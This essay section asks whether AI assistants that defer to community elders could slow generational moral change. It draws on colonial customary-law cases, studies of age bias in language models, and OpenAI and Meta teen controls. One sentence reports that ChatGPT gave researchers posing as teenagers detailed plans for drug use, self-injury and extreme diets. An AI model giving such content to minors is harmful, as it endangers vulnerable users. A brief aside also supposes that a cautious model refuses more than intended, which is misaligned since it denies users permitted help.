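The experiments on AI did not cover the people or circumstances that matter most here. Teng and colleagues' participants were mostly in their early twenties, and Tamura and colleagues' youngest was 19. Neither study followed anyone for longer than about two weeks, and both had a chatbot argue against a person's first judgement, which few assistants do without being asked. None of the three experiments had the AI present itself as speaking for the elders of the participant's own community.

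Researchers could test this directly by giving sixteen-year-olds an assistant for everyday use and varying only how it answers questions about local values. One version would present the elders' opinion as the community's, while another would describe how opinions differ between old and young people. A third group would have no assistant, so researchers could tell whether either version had more influence than the parents and grandparents it partly replaced.

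The numerical example gives an idea of the size. There, a filter lowers support among the first cohort it reaches from 80 to 75 per cent. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large between two groups, using the conventional 5 per cent threshold for significance. The standard formula is:

people per group = 7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

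The 7.84 comes from the chosen threshold and chance of detection, the terms in brackets measure how much answers vary within each group, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. If a quarter of the participants dropped out, as in Beijing, each group would have to start with more than 1,400 people, compared with the 53 participants Teng and colleagues had. The number would rise further because friends would tell each other what their assistants had said, so the researchers would need to assign whole schools to each version.

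Participants would have to stay in the study until their mid-twenties, when attitudes become more stable. Even then, the study would cover only one cohort, whereas most of the slowing in the example builds up over several.

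## What happened when governments relied on elders to state custom

British officials in colonial Africa faced a problem much like that of a developer who wants an AI assistant to respect local values. They wanted to govern by local custom but often did not know what it was, so they asked chiefs and older men. Courts then applied the answers to everyone, including wives, daughters and younger sons who might have answered differently. The results emerged over several cohorts, far longer than any experiment could run.

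### How customs became rules

Frederick Lugard, once Governor-General of Nigeria, put in place the policy known as indirect rule. Under it, the British kept chiefs in office and left most family disputes to customary law, which grows out of a community's own practice.

Much customary practice was open to argument. When a wife left her husband, for instance, the two families might bargain over how much of the bridewealth (the cattle or goods his family had given hers) should be returned. The outcome could depend on how he had treated her, whether they had children and who spoke up at the meeting. But a court needs a rule it can reuse. An official who asked an old man what happened to bridewealth after a divorce would probably get a rule, mixed with the old man's opinion of what ought to happen.

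In *Law, Custom and Social Order*, Chanock argues that much of the customary family law in what are now Malawi and Zambia took shape under colonial rule. Young men were earning wages away from home, and women were leaving their marriages. Older men, who were losing control over both, told officials that custom had been stricter in the past, and the courts enforced the rules they described.

The historian Terence Ranger (1983) similarly argues in *The Invention of Tradition in Colonial Africa* that officials turned flexible customs into fixed rules. Old men then appealed to those rules to control the young, he says, and men appealed to them to control women.

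Mahmood Mamdani's *Citizen and Subject* (1996) puts more weight on force. Before colonial rule, a chief who demanded too much of his people might lose them to a neighbouring chief or face opposition from his own council. Colonial governments backed the chief with police and let him make rules, judge disputes and punish offenders, an arrangement Mamdani called "decentralized despotism".

In parts of southern Africa, officials at first tried to free women from what they saw as the tyranny of husbands and fathers. When wage labour and migration unsettled the countryside, officials turned back to chiefs and male elders to restore order. The elders' version of custom won partly because it had become useful to the government.

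### An inheritance rule in South Africa

The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004) details what happened to the rule of male primogeniture. Under this rule, a man's eldest son succeeded him. If he left no male descendants, his father succeeded him, followed by the father's other male descendants in the male line.

In an extended family living together on shared property, the heir took over the dead man's duties along with his goods, and had to support his dependants. *Customary succession and the development of customary law* describes the older principle as a loose rule that let the oldest male take the dead man's place and manage his possessions for the family's benefit.

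The Black Administration Act of 1927 and its regulations required officials to distribute the property of many Africans who died without a will according to "Black law and custom". Statutes, textbooks, expert writings and court decisions fixed what the custom was. The written version favoured household heads, the kind of men officials usually consulted. The judgment quotes the legal scholar Nhlapo, who argued that wives had previously had strong rights to use land. Everyone under a household head had counted as a minor, even a married son who had not yet set up his own home. Colonial law kept the head's control of property, dropped the wives' rights to land and made women's status as minors permanent.

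Officials had little reason to question this version, because it resembled their own law. McLoughlin, president of the Native Appeal Court, said that keeping African women under guardianship did not offend natural justice, since the country's common law placed a similar restriction on many married women. Parliament later removed such restrictions from the common law one by one, while customary law stayed much as officials had written it. This is some evidence that writing the custom down delayed change, though a parliament elected almost entirely by white voters may simply have cared less about African women.

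By 2002, a magistrate could apply the written rule on inheritance without asking an elder. In October of that year, a carpenter named Vuyo Mgolombane died without a will in Khayelitsha, a township in Cape Town. He had lived since 1990 with Nontupheko Bhe, a domestic worker, and they had two daughters, aged about eight and one. The family lived in a temporary shelter on land he had bought with state housing subsidies, and he had bought materials to build a house there. Under the written rule, the magistrate passed over both girls and made Mgolombane's father the sole heir. The father lived far away in the Eastern Cape and planned to sell the land to pay for the funeral. Bhe went to court because she feared the sale would leave her and the girls homeless.

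Charlotte Shibi's brother died in Pretoria in 1995, leaving no wife, children or living parents. The magistrate opened an inquiry into who should inherit, and could summon anyone who might help. After a court upheld the rule in another case, she abandoned the inquiry and put a male cousin in charge of the estate without telling Ms Shibi. Relatives, including the cousin's own mother, complained that he was misusing the money. The magistrate replaced him with a lawyer, who gave the remaining 11,468 rand to a different male cousin.

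Meanwhile, many families had changed how they handled inheritance. South Africa's Law Reform Commission reported that widows often took over their husbands' land, especially when they had young children to raise. It also suggested that youngest sons might be replacing eldest sons as heirs. The customary rule had once obliged the male heir to look after his relatives, but now he could use it to take their home without supporting them.

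### Objections from historians

Some officials saw the danger of freezing custom and tried to avoid it. Officials in Kenya received a circular despatch saying that custom was changing very rapidly and that anything which set it in its present form was undesirable. Scholars also use "codification" for different practices. Ranger seems to include written court decisions and collections of customs, while Chanock reserves the word for customs that governments enacted as a legal code. This difference matters because a magistrate can depart from a notebook of old cases more easily than from a statute.

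Women and other people with little power used the courts as well. Richard Roberts, in *Litigants and Households* (2005), describes wives in French Soudan, now Mali, who sought divorces in the new colonial courts. In western Kenya in the early 1930s, tenants with no clan claim to the land they farmed used arguments about custom to try to gain control of it. Several groups had often fought over the law that resulted, and elders did not dictate all of it. Christian missions also influenced the marriage laws that governments enacted in Malawi.

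Custom also kept changing where officials weren't watching. *Customary Law in One Area of 20th Century Africa* describes how the customary law of the Chagga people of Kilimanjaro, in Tanzania, adapted as conditions changed and often interacted with state law. At one mourning gathering, a grandmother claimed a goat as repayment for raising her daughter's child. Chagga custom allowed a grandmother who lived alone to ask for a grandchild to live with her. An account of custom taken only from male household heads could easily have left out her claim.

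These objections count strongly against the idea that governments froze custom itself, but less against the claim that they froze the version courts enforced, since the magistrates in the Bhe and Shibi cases were still using an outdated rule. The outdated version could do harm without changing anyone's mind, as with weighting without influence in the numerical example.

### Official and living customary law

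In *Bhe*, the judges distinguished official customary law, which appears in statutes and textbooks, from living customary law, the rules people follow as circumstances change. They found that the official law generally reflected the living law poorly and sometimes distorted it.

The court struck down the section of the 1927 Act that governed inheritance because that section made the law for a person's estate depend on skin colour. The court also held that male primogeniture, as a rule of inheritance, violated women's rights to equality and dignity and discriminated unfairly against children born outside marriage. It left open whether the rule could still determine who became a traditional leader.

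The judges did not replace the official rule with the living one because they lacked the evidence to establish what the living rule was, and families had adapted the custom in different ways. The court had notified the chairperson of the National House of Traditional Leaders about the case but received no submission. Deciding case by case would have been slow, and magistrates would probably have kept applying the written rule.

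The majority therefore applied the country's ordinary inheritance statute, adapted for men with more than one wife, until Parliament could pass a new law. Families could still agree on a different division, as long as officials checked that stronger relatives were not exploiting weaker ones.

One judge, Ngcobo, disagreed and would have developed the customary rule to comply with the Constitution. The legal scholar van Niekerk argues that abolishing a rule so central to customary law would have little practical effect and would widen the gap between official and living law. If people ignored the old official rule when it no longer suited them, they may ignore its replacement too.

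Even a well-meaning court has trouble finding out what people currently do, because it mostly hears from the parties to a dispute, whose version of custom may be held only by a minority. Once a judge writes that version down, it can become a new official rule. An AI developer who surveyed a whole community would hear from more people, but the written result would also go out of date.

### How the Valoyi changed their own rule

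Four years later, the same court considered a community whose leaders had changed a rule themselves. *The Role of Traditional Authorities in Developing Customary Laws* (Mmusinyane, 2009) describes the case of the Valoyi in Limpopo, in northern South Africa. The position of hosi, or leader, had passed through the male line for five generations. When Hosi Fofoza Nwamitwa died in 1968, his eldest child was a daughter, Tinyiko Shilubana. He had no son, so his brother Richard became hosi.

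In 1996, the Valoyi Royal Council unanimously decided to return the position to Fofoza's line. The council acknowledged in its resolution that the Valoyi had not allowed a daughter to inherit in the past, but reasoned that under the new Constitution "she is also equal to a male child". Ms Shilubana did not want to displace her uncle, so he continued to rule. He endorsed her appointment in 1997 and withdrew his support in 2001, the year he died. The royal family, the tribal council, local government representatives and civic groups then proclaimed her hosi again. Richard's son Sidwell went to court to stop her inauguration.

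Two lower courts sided with Sidwell because past practice would have given him the position. In *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008), the Constitutional Court reversed their decisions. It held that past practice is enough to establish a customary rule when nothing suggests that the rule has changed, but not when a community's present practice points to a change. If courts required complete consistency with the past, they would enforce laws that communities had abandoned.

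The judges then asked who had the power to change the rule. The traditional authorities were the community's highest body on succession. If they could not change it, nobody in the community could, and the Valoyi would have had to ask a court before installing any woman while a suitable male heir was available. The court weighed the change against legal certainty and Sidwell's interests. He expected to become hosi but had no established right to the position, so the leaders' decision stood. Ms Shilubana was 66 by then, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Court recognises right of woman to be chief of her tribe* (2008).

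The decision changed little. A Valoyi hosi still had to be born into the royal family, and the court left the Valoyi authorities to decide who would succeed Ms Shilubana. Communities still could not change custom however they liked, because a rule that moved away from equality between men and women would have faced the same constitutional objection as the rule in *Bhe*.

The Valoyi leaders were the older authority in this dispute, and their challenger relied on the old rule. A record of the custom made in 1968 would have given the wrong answer in 2001. A record of Hosi Richard's 1997 support for Ms Shilubana would have been out of date within four years, because he withdrew it. But an assistant that deferred to the Royal Council in 1996 would have supported the change.

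### Grandmothers and the treatment of girls

The Grandmother Project, a Senegalese and American organisation, works with older women around Vélingara in southern Senegal. Its programme, Girls' Holistic Development, aims to delay marriage and pregnancy, keep girls in school and end female genital cutting, the removal of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Older women often have authority over these matters. The programme gives them more knowledge and public recognition, and encourages the generations to talk to each other. Its designers expected this to make attitudes and norms more favourable to girls.

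The organisation and Georgetown University's Institute for Reproductive Health evaluated the programme through a qualitative study in September 2018 and a quantitative one in February 2019. The Institute for Reproductive Health (2020) calls this a realist evaluation, which examines whether a programme works, how, and for whom. *Grandmothers Project*, the Communication Initiative's summary of the quantitative report, quotes the report's conclusion that the programme "appears" to be shifting norms in ways likely to create lasting support for girls.

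*Grandmother-inclusive intergenerational approaches*, a 2023 article, calls the evidence rigorous and says that the programme has shifted the norms behind cutting, child marriage and leaving school early. The evaluators' own wording is less confident. The evaluation was also not fully independent, since the journal article about it, *Transforming social norms to improve girl-child health and well-being* (Kohli, Shaw and colleagues, 2021), includes authors from the Grandmother Project. A change in norms also does not necessarily mean that fewer girls are cut. Senegal banned cutting in 1999, so families have a reason not to admit to it.

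A fair test would have to compare villages in the programme with similar villages nearby, because cutting varies widely within Senegal. *Trends in female genital mutilation (FGM) among Senegalese women and their daughters*, which covers 2015 to 2023, reports that the odds of cutting in the central region of Diourbel were about 3 per cent of those in its reference region, after adjusting for other differences between women. Most people in the central regions are Wolof, who do not practise cutting, while several groups in the south do. A comparison between Vélingara and the national average would therefore reflect Vélingara's ethnic makeup more than the programme's effect.

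Despite these limits, the project is a useful counterexample to the colonial cases because it treats elders' opinions as open to change through discussion. If a developer had collected the same grandmothers' ratings before the programme began, an assistant might have kept repeating views that some of the women later gave up. According to the 2023 article, programmes that set young people against elders damage trust between generations and make communities more dependent on outside organisations. An assistant that taught girls to ignore their grandmothers could cause the same harm.

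However, the organisation wanted less cutting and fewer child marriages from the outset and recruited elders to help achieve that, so the grandmothers did not have the final say over the programme's aims. Colonial officials also preferred elders who told them what suited their plans. Because outsiders influenced elders in both cases, someone who approves of the Senegalese programme and condemns indirect rule has to justify the distinction by the difference in aims and methods.

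### Where the comparison with AI fails

Colonial courts are only an analogy for AI systems. A magistrate could take a house away from a widow, and police would enforce the order. Someone who dislikes an assistant's answer about marriage can close the app, unless a school, employer or government has made the answer binding. The South African rule could harm people who had never believed in it, whereas an assistant can do harm only by influencing its users or the people who make decisions about them.

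Colonial governments also wanted cheap administration, political order and racial separation, motives that developers generally do not share. The 1927 Act made the Governor-General "supreme chief" of all Africans and let him order whole communities off their land. A developer may consult elders because the community asked for it, or because elders speak the language best. This arrangement is less sinister, but the developer can still end up with the opinions of the few people who were easiest to reach.

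A developer can retrain a model or change its instructions much more easily and quickly than a government can replace a statute. The inheritance rules in the 1927 Act lasted until the 2004 judgment in *Bhe*, although the Law Reform Commission had proposed a replacement more than six years earlier. But before anyone can correct a model, people must notice that practice has changed and agree on what it has become, which the judges in *Bhe* could not do from the evidence before them. Otherwise the model's answers stay fixed, like the frozen record in the numerical example.

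The analogy with colonial courts may understate the risk from AI in one respect. Those courts differed from district to district, and families settled many disputes without them. A single assistant could give thousands of young people the same account of custom in private, where no older relative can interrupt to assert her own claim.

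## What current AI systems do: whose values they resemble and who limits them

The companies behind general-purpose AI assistants do not normally give elders a special say, whereas colonial officials took their account of custom from chiefs and older men. In an early study, language models' values were closer to those of young adults than to those of people their grandparents' age.

### The lean towards the young in early models

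In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) put World Values Survey questions to six language models, including the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and compared the answers with those of about 94,000 people. The questions fell into thirteen categories, such as religious values and happiness. Because small changes of wording can alter a model's answer, they asked each question in eight versions and averaged the results. On 95.5 per cent of questions, more than half of the eight answers were the same option or neighbouring ones.

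They sorted the people into six age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over, in each of 62 countries. For each category they then condensed a group's average answers into three numbers, chosen to preserve as much as possible of the variation between groups. This makes every group a point in space, and the model another point, so the gap between them is an ordinary distance:

distance = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²]

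Liu and colleagues rank six age groups within each country by how close they are to the model, from 1 for the nearest to 6 for the farthest. Their trend coefficient is the slope of a straight line fitted through the ranks, from the youngest group to the oldest. The coefficient is 1 if the ranks run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, with the model closest to the youngest group, and −1 if they run the other way. Ranks of 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5 give 0.89.

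Liu and colleagues describe the coefficient as the slope of the gap in values, but their formula uses only the ranks. A model that is slightly closer to each younger group therefore gets the same score as one that is much closer. The coefficient measures the direction and consistency of the lean, but not its size.

In the United States and China, the models' values were closer to those of younger people in most categories, though not in happiness and well-being. This tendency was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and Liu and colleagues left the reasons to later research.

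A model can be closer to the young than to the old without being much like either. On some questions, the models' answers were far from those of every age group. Liu and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences pushes models towards extreme positions, such as that of an extreme atheist. If a model's answers give religion no importance, they will be closest to those of the least religious age group, even if most people in that group pray.

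This would affect the pace of change. In the numerical example, even an assistant that mirrored people in their twenties slowed change slightly. When λ is 0.2, one that always stayed a step ahead of them would leave the pace at ten points a decade, and one that stayed two steps ahead would raise it to 13.3. An assistant with a fixed extreme position would lose this effect once young people caught up with it.

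Liu and colleagues worried that a model unaware of traditional beliefs might answer older users less respectfully, and that people who trust established organisations might be slow to doubt a mistake stated confidently. On this view, giving more weight to older people's values would correct a bias. But the survey's over-65s were ordinary respondents, few of whom would have held an elder's authority.

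As a simple correction, the researchers began each question by telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country and age group. In eight of the thirteen categories, this brought ChatGPT's answers no closer to those of Americans in the intended age groups. It did help with some individual questions. When told to answer as an older person, for instance, ChatGPT gave answers that reflected older Americans' more frequent listening to radio news. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate prompts might have worked better.

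They also warn against correcting too crudely. Fewer old Americans than young ones get information from social media, but many still do, so a model that applied the average to every older user would often be wrong. Similarly, a model that had learned that people over 65 in the valley oppose marrying out could misrepresent a 70-year-old who had done it herself.

### Evidence on newer models

All six models are now several generations old, and a newer model trained on different text and feedback might not lean the same way. The four current models that Daryani and colleagues tested give mixed evidence. Most erred towards tolerance and gender equality, as a model that leans towards the young would in many countries, but most also predicted slightly too traditional answers on religion and family norms. The evidence is also indirect, because these models were predicting other people's answers,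 whereas Liu and colleagues mostly asked for answers without naming any group. A model could predict a country's opinions accurately and still lean towards the young when it gives its own.

An assistant meant to represent a community also has to know how opinion varies within it. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested this on 17 models, using discussions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model was given a profile of a community, a post and about four possible replies, and asked which reply the community would prefer. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, chose correctly 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

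Lin and Wei then asked the models to predict the whole spread of preferences, which proved harder. Even the best model's prediction ranked the right reply first only 35 per cent of the time. The models had particular trouble with minority views and were less accurate about small communities than about popular ones. More detailed information improved the predictions, and raw conversations helped more than a summary.

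Reddit votes are a rough measure of what a community values. The site publishes only net scores, so Lin and Wei had to estimate how many votes each reply received for and against. Reddit forums are also very different from villages where people all know each other. But if models miss minority views even in communities that write everything down, they will probably do no better in a valley of two thousand adults who disagree about marriage in private, unrecorded conversations. An assistant could then present the elders' opinion as everybody's, even without being instructed to favour them, because theirs was the opinion on record.

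### Why a model that leans young can still defer to elders

A model's default lean shapes its answers unless someone has told it to do otherwise. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes the order of authority that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has set for its models. OpenAI's rules come first. Developers, the organisations that build services on a model, can customise it within those rules, and users can shape its answers within the limits set by both. A council that commissioned an assistant would act as the developer, so its instructions would outrank those of the girl using it.

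The failure of Liu and colleagues' age prompts is little reassurance here. They asked a model to imitate the average opinions of an age group across many questions, which requires knowing those opinions. A model does not need that knowledge to follow a council that dictates its own answer on marriage, and the instruction would work even if the model's own answers resembled those of a twenty-year-old in Los Angeles.

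Restricting the sources a model can draw on has a similar effect. In *AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, Vaughan and Woolagoodja used Claude, a publicly available general-purpose model made by Anthropic, to study the culture of the Wororra people of north-western Australia. They directed it to answer only from selected research, verified archives and records that the community had approved.

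Instructions cover only the questions their writers anticipated. A council might forbid discussion of marrying outsiders but overlook homework, so a girl writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* would get the model's usual answers about disobedient daughters. Restricting the assistant's sources leaves fewer such gaps but makes it less useful for everything else.

OpenAI's rules might limit what a council could do. Maginative reports that the updated rules favour intellectual freedom and allow discussion of controversial subjects. A council could still keep its assistant to one approved answer if this is only the model's default behaviour, which developers can narrow, but not if OpenAI treats it as a rule that developers can't override.

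### Teen modes set by companies

Companies set most of the limits that teenagers meet in the best-known AI assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate is based partly on the kinds of questions people ask, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Teens, Promising a More Age-Appropriate Chatbot*. Meta also uses AI to identify likely teenagers, and applies its protections even to those who claim to be adults, according to Mosseri and Wang's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025).

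OpenAI describes its safeguards by type of danger: self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities, and explicit sexual or graphic material. The teen version of ChatGPT should also not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or suggest that it has feelings. As background to these rules, Republic World reports that in 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers, and ChatGPT gave them detailed plans for drug use, self-injury and extreme diets, usually after a warning.

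Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes a standard inspired by the criteria for films suitable from age 13 and by feedback from parents. The standard is meant to keep Meta AI, the company's assistant, from giving teenagers answers that would seem out of place in such a film. Meta says it did not work with the film industry's ratings body, which has not endorsed the standard.

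Parents' feedback on this standard affects every teenager, including those whose own parents would have chosen differently. This is a mild form of weighting, since older people help decide what counts as suitable for teenagers, who may have had no say. But Meta also consults youth advisers, and most parents of teenagers are a generation younger than the elders of the valley.

### What parents can see and change

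OpenAI's teen version works without any action by parents, but parents who want more control can link their account to their child's. Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, when the controls first appeared, parents could switch off voice conversations, the assistant's memory of earlier chats, image generation, and the use of conversations to train models. Parents can also set quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. The 2026 version also lets families choose study hours, when ChatGPT by default guides the teenager through problems step by step.

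Parents with liberal views could also use ChatGPT's parental controls to give a teenager more freedom than OpenAI would. BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT* reported that parents could turn off the limits on graphic content, sexual or violent role play and extreme beauty ideals, but their children could not.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that linking gives parents no access to conversations or chat history, and that either person can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, ChatGPT notifies the parent. The parent's settings then no longer apply, but the teenager stays in the teen version because that depends on age, not on the link.

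OpenAI alerts parents in a few high-risk situations. In July 2026 it extended these alerts to cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, and in August it announced alerts about eating disorders. According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, the alerts are not meant to cover fiction, news, political discussion or abstract questions, so a teenager who asks whether God exists should not trigger one.

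A parent's control over a child's ChatGPT account ends in adulthood. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that parents can no longer manage an account once the parental controls are removed. Only the teenager, not a parent, can verify the teenager's age. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, the model's instructions for adult users balance safety and helpfulness against the user's autonomy.

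On 5 October 2026, Meta extended its parental supervision tools to the standalone Meta AI app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Parents who turn on supervision can see which topics their teenager has asked about in the past seven days, but not the conversations. They can also replace the standard setting with Limited Content, which further restricts what the teenager can discuss. Parents can set up supervision in the app or through Family Center, Meta's website for parents (Infobae, 2026, *Padres y tutores ya pueden ver qué temas consultan sus hijos*).

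Meta's list of topics includes several that matter to elders. "Spirituality" covers traditional and alternative faiths, "Relationships" covers couples, families and self-identity, and another topic covers current events. A parent sees up to ten topics at a time, and the teenager can see the same list. According to Meta, each topic appears with all its possible sub-topics, so a father who sees "Relationships" cannot tell whether his daughter asked about a boyfriend or a quarrel with her brother. A topic appears even if Meta AI declined to answer.

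Like blocking, showing parents a list of their child's topics can limit what the child asks. A girl who knows that her father will see "Spirituality" on Sunday may decide not to ask about leaving the faith, even though Meta AI would have answered her. Or she may ask anyway, because a question about the history of Lent would produce the same heading. Meta does not intend the list as surveillance. It suggests questions parents can use to start a conversation, advises them to look at the topics with their child, and reminds them that wanting to work some things out alone is part of growing up. But a father determined to keep his daughter in the faith can ignore this advice.

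In April 2026, Meta was also developing alerts for parents whose teenager tried to discuss suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. In late October, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that the company would alert parents to repeated searches of this kind on Facebook and notify them about conversations with Meta AI.

All these powers depend on parents knowing that their child uses an assistant. In a survey of American families in autumn 2025, Pew Research Center found that 64 per cent of teenagers used AI chatbots, while 51 per cent of parents said their teenager did. Most of the other parents were unsure, and 18 per cent said no. About four in ten parents had never talked to their teenager about chatbots. Among parents with household incomes below $30,000, 43 per cent had talked to their teenager about them, compared with 56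 per cent of those in higher-income households.

The Pew figure also puts a rough limit on an assistant's reach. If only 64 per cent of newcomers in the numerical example used the assistant, and λ was 0.2 for each of them, the average pull would be about 0.13. An assistant that mirrored the two oldest cohorts would then slow change to 5.5 points a decade instead of 4.2. Many teenagers who use a chatbot never ask it about morals, so the average pull could be much lower.

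About eight in ten parents would accept their teenager using a chatbot to search for information and half would accept it for getting news, but only 18 per cent would accept it for emotional support or advice. A question about whether to marry against one's family's wishes is partly a request for information and partly for advice, so it is unclear from these answers how many parents would want to block it.

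### Limits on danger and limits on viewpoint

For generational change, the only limits that count as filtering are limits on viewpoint, which keep a teenager from encountering an argument or learning that some people live differently. Limits on dangerous content, such as instructions for starving herself, don't count.

Nearly everything that OpenAI and Meta describe belongs to the first kind. Neither company's list of parental controls includes a switch for religion, politics or marriage. OpenAI has started publishing tests of how its models behave with users under 18, which cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. These tests don't measure whether a model describes a disagreement about arranged marriage fairly.

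Some limits could still affect viewpoint. Meta AI will not engage in "romantic or sexual conversations" with teenagers. A ban only on flirting with the assistant would have nothing to do with moral attitudes, but if the rule also covers questions about love, it removes a subject on which the old and the young often disagree. Meta evidently expects teenagers to raise such matters, because its topic list includes couples and relationship struggles, but a cautious model could still refuse more than Meta intended. The Limited Content setting is even less clear, since its name and description would fit either a ban on swearing or a ban on discussing sexuality.

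Encouraging users to seek help from other people may also lead AI systems to defer to elders. One of the four commitments in OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* is to promote offline relationships and trusted resources. This is sensible for a girl who is thinking of hurting herself, but if a girl wants to know why some people in her religion marry outsiders, advice to talk to a trusted adult could send her to the people whose view she was hoping to compare with others. The valley's assistant did this when it suggested an elder. A model that answered her question first and then suggested talking to someone would avoid the problem.

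Two companies' controls are weak evidence about the whole market, because a specialist supplier could offer a school or a church much narrower ones using only the standing instructions that any organisation can give its own assistant. OpenAI lets school districts manage their own access to ChatGPT, although this does not necessarily include control over viewpoints. Deference to religious or customary leaders is more likely to appear in the instructions for purpose-built assistants than in ChatGPT's parental settings.

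### Knowledge that a community controls

Some Indigenous people want AI systems that are accountable to their own communities, for reasons largely unrelated to shielding teenagers from new ideas. Francis Woolagoodja's grandfather, a Wororra lawman, shared cultural knowledge with missionaries, film-makers and linguists for more than forty years. Their recordings and notes are now held in institutions thousands of kilometres from the community. Vaughan and Woolagoodja are working with the grandfather's descendants to bring the material back. They used Claude to read difficult handwriting, compare family trees and organise hundreds of scanned files, which took hours instead of the usual months.

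Genealogies determine who may speak for an area of Country, the Aboriginal term for land and everything connected with it. Heritage records influence legal decisions about land rights. When outsiders hold these records, the community has little power to correct mistakes. Vaughan and Woolagoodja quote traditional owners complaining that people "are making up their own story about us".

Vaughan and Woolagoodja propose a closed AI system, governed by the community and built on verified sources that its members had collectively endorsed. The system, still a concept in development, would be particularly for young people who live in town, far from Country. They would learn by asking it questions, which Vaughan and Woolagoodja consider closer to the oral tradition than reading an academic paper. It would give them access to knowledge now held in distant archives, whereas a filter would restrict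 what they could see.

But some of that knowledge is restricted, and access may depend on a person's gender, age or ceremonial authority. Vaughan and Woolagoodja object that general-purpose AI does not understand these restrictions. A system that followed them might play a recording for one cousin but not another. A restriction based on ceremonial authority may also continue into adulthood, unlike a parent's control over a ChatGPT account, which ends when the child turns 18.

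Wororra tradition combines law, history, kinship and ceremony in its songs, stories and dances, so a young person who cannot access a restricted song may also miss what it teaches about kinship. Such restrictions do not normally keep young people from reading about marriage elsewhere, but they may leave them with less knowledge to draw on when arguing about whom a person may marry. That would strengthen the elders' position even if the system never gave an opinion about marriage.

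The proposed system might also freeze the culture it is meant to pass on. Much of the archive records what one man told outsiders decades ago. If young people treated the archive as definitive, it could become like South Africa's written customary law, which courts kept applying after families had changed their practice. Vaughan and Woolagoodja recognize that culture changes, and report the Elders' insistence that theirs is alive, not a museum exhibit. Under their plan, the community would control the sources and could add to or replace them. Younger members' say in these changes is likely to matter a great deal, but the phrase "collectively endorsed" does not specify whether they would have one.

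### Doubts about an "AI Elder"

*'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) describes another Australian study, which combined surveys with yarning circles (group conversations in which people share stories and knowledge). The researchers showed Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander participants an AI-generated picture of an older Indigenous man in futuristic equipment and asked whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for instance to someone reconnecting with their culture.

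The participants were doubtful and asked whom such an Elder would speak for, whom it would answer to, and how it could have a real relationship with a community. Carlson and Worrell explain that people trust Elders because of their relationships and responsibilities, and because the community can hold them to account over many years. Knowledge alone does not make someone an Elder. One participant said that cultural authority "must always sit with mob", meaning with Indigenous people.

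The participants objected that a machine would claim an Elder's authority without an Elder's obligations. This differs from the worry that an AI might slow moral change by giving elders too much influence over the young, but the two concerns are connected through accountability. A community can argue with a living Elder, remind her of what she said last year and turn to someone else if she behaves badly. If this accountability is part of what has allowed elders' judgements to change, a system that took over their authority without it would be harder to correct.

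The participants also had reasons from experience. Carlson and Worrell mention Robodebt, an automated government scheme that wrongly demanded money from Australians who had received welfare. Participants expected automated decisions to be harder to see and challenge, feared that AI would flatten Indigenous knowledge, and suspected that governments would use it to fill gaps in underfunded services. An AI Elder could easily become a cheap substitute for paying real Elders to teach.

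Carlson and Worrell call the reaction blunt but do not say how many people shared it, or whether younger participants felt differently from older ones. A picture of a man in high-tech gear may have provoked a more hostile response than a searchable archive would have. The Wororra proposal is compatible with most of what the participants said, since it would leave authority with the community and not present the software as an Elder. Participants did not want to avoid AI altogether. One feared that Indigenous people would be left behind, and wanted them to help design and train the systems so that the technology did not reproduce existing imbalances of power.

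## Whether slowing moral change is a loss

If the valley's assistant works as its critics fear, young people there will go on thinking about marriage much as their grandparents do. Villagers might disagree about whether this would be a disaster or a relief. Surveys can't settle the disagreement, partly because newer cohorts are not always more liberal, and partly because surveys record what people value, not what they ought to value. The closest existing debate is in medicine, where philosophers and scientists have long argued over what would happen to a society's morals if people lived far longer.

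### If old people stopped dying

In *The ethics of human life extension*, Gyngell (2015) argues that radically longer lives could make human populations less able to adapt, both culturally and biologically. He thinks this could leave people more vulnerable to extinction, damage institutions that promote well-being and impede moral progress. *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research*, an article he co-wrote for The Conversation, explains how moral progress could suffer. A society of very long-lived people would have to cut its birth rate to avoid overcrowding, so it would have few newcomers. People tend to look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, including moral ones, and those who formed their moral views a century ago would still hold power. Past societies endorsed slavery and outlawed homosexuality, and ours has probably made mistakes it cannot yet see,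 which would take longer to find with fewer newcomers.

The argument requires only that the young be less attached to the existing answer than the old, not that they be wiser. A man who chose husbands for his three daughters has a strong motive not to conclude that he wronged them, and his granddaughter has a much weaker one. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* quotes the sociologist Steve Fuller, who writes that breaks in human thought have often needed generations "unburdened with the experience of their elders". But newcomers also lack their elders' knowledge of what went wrong last time.

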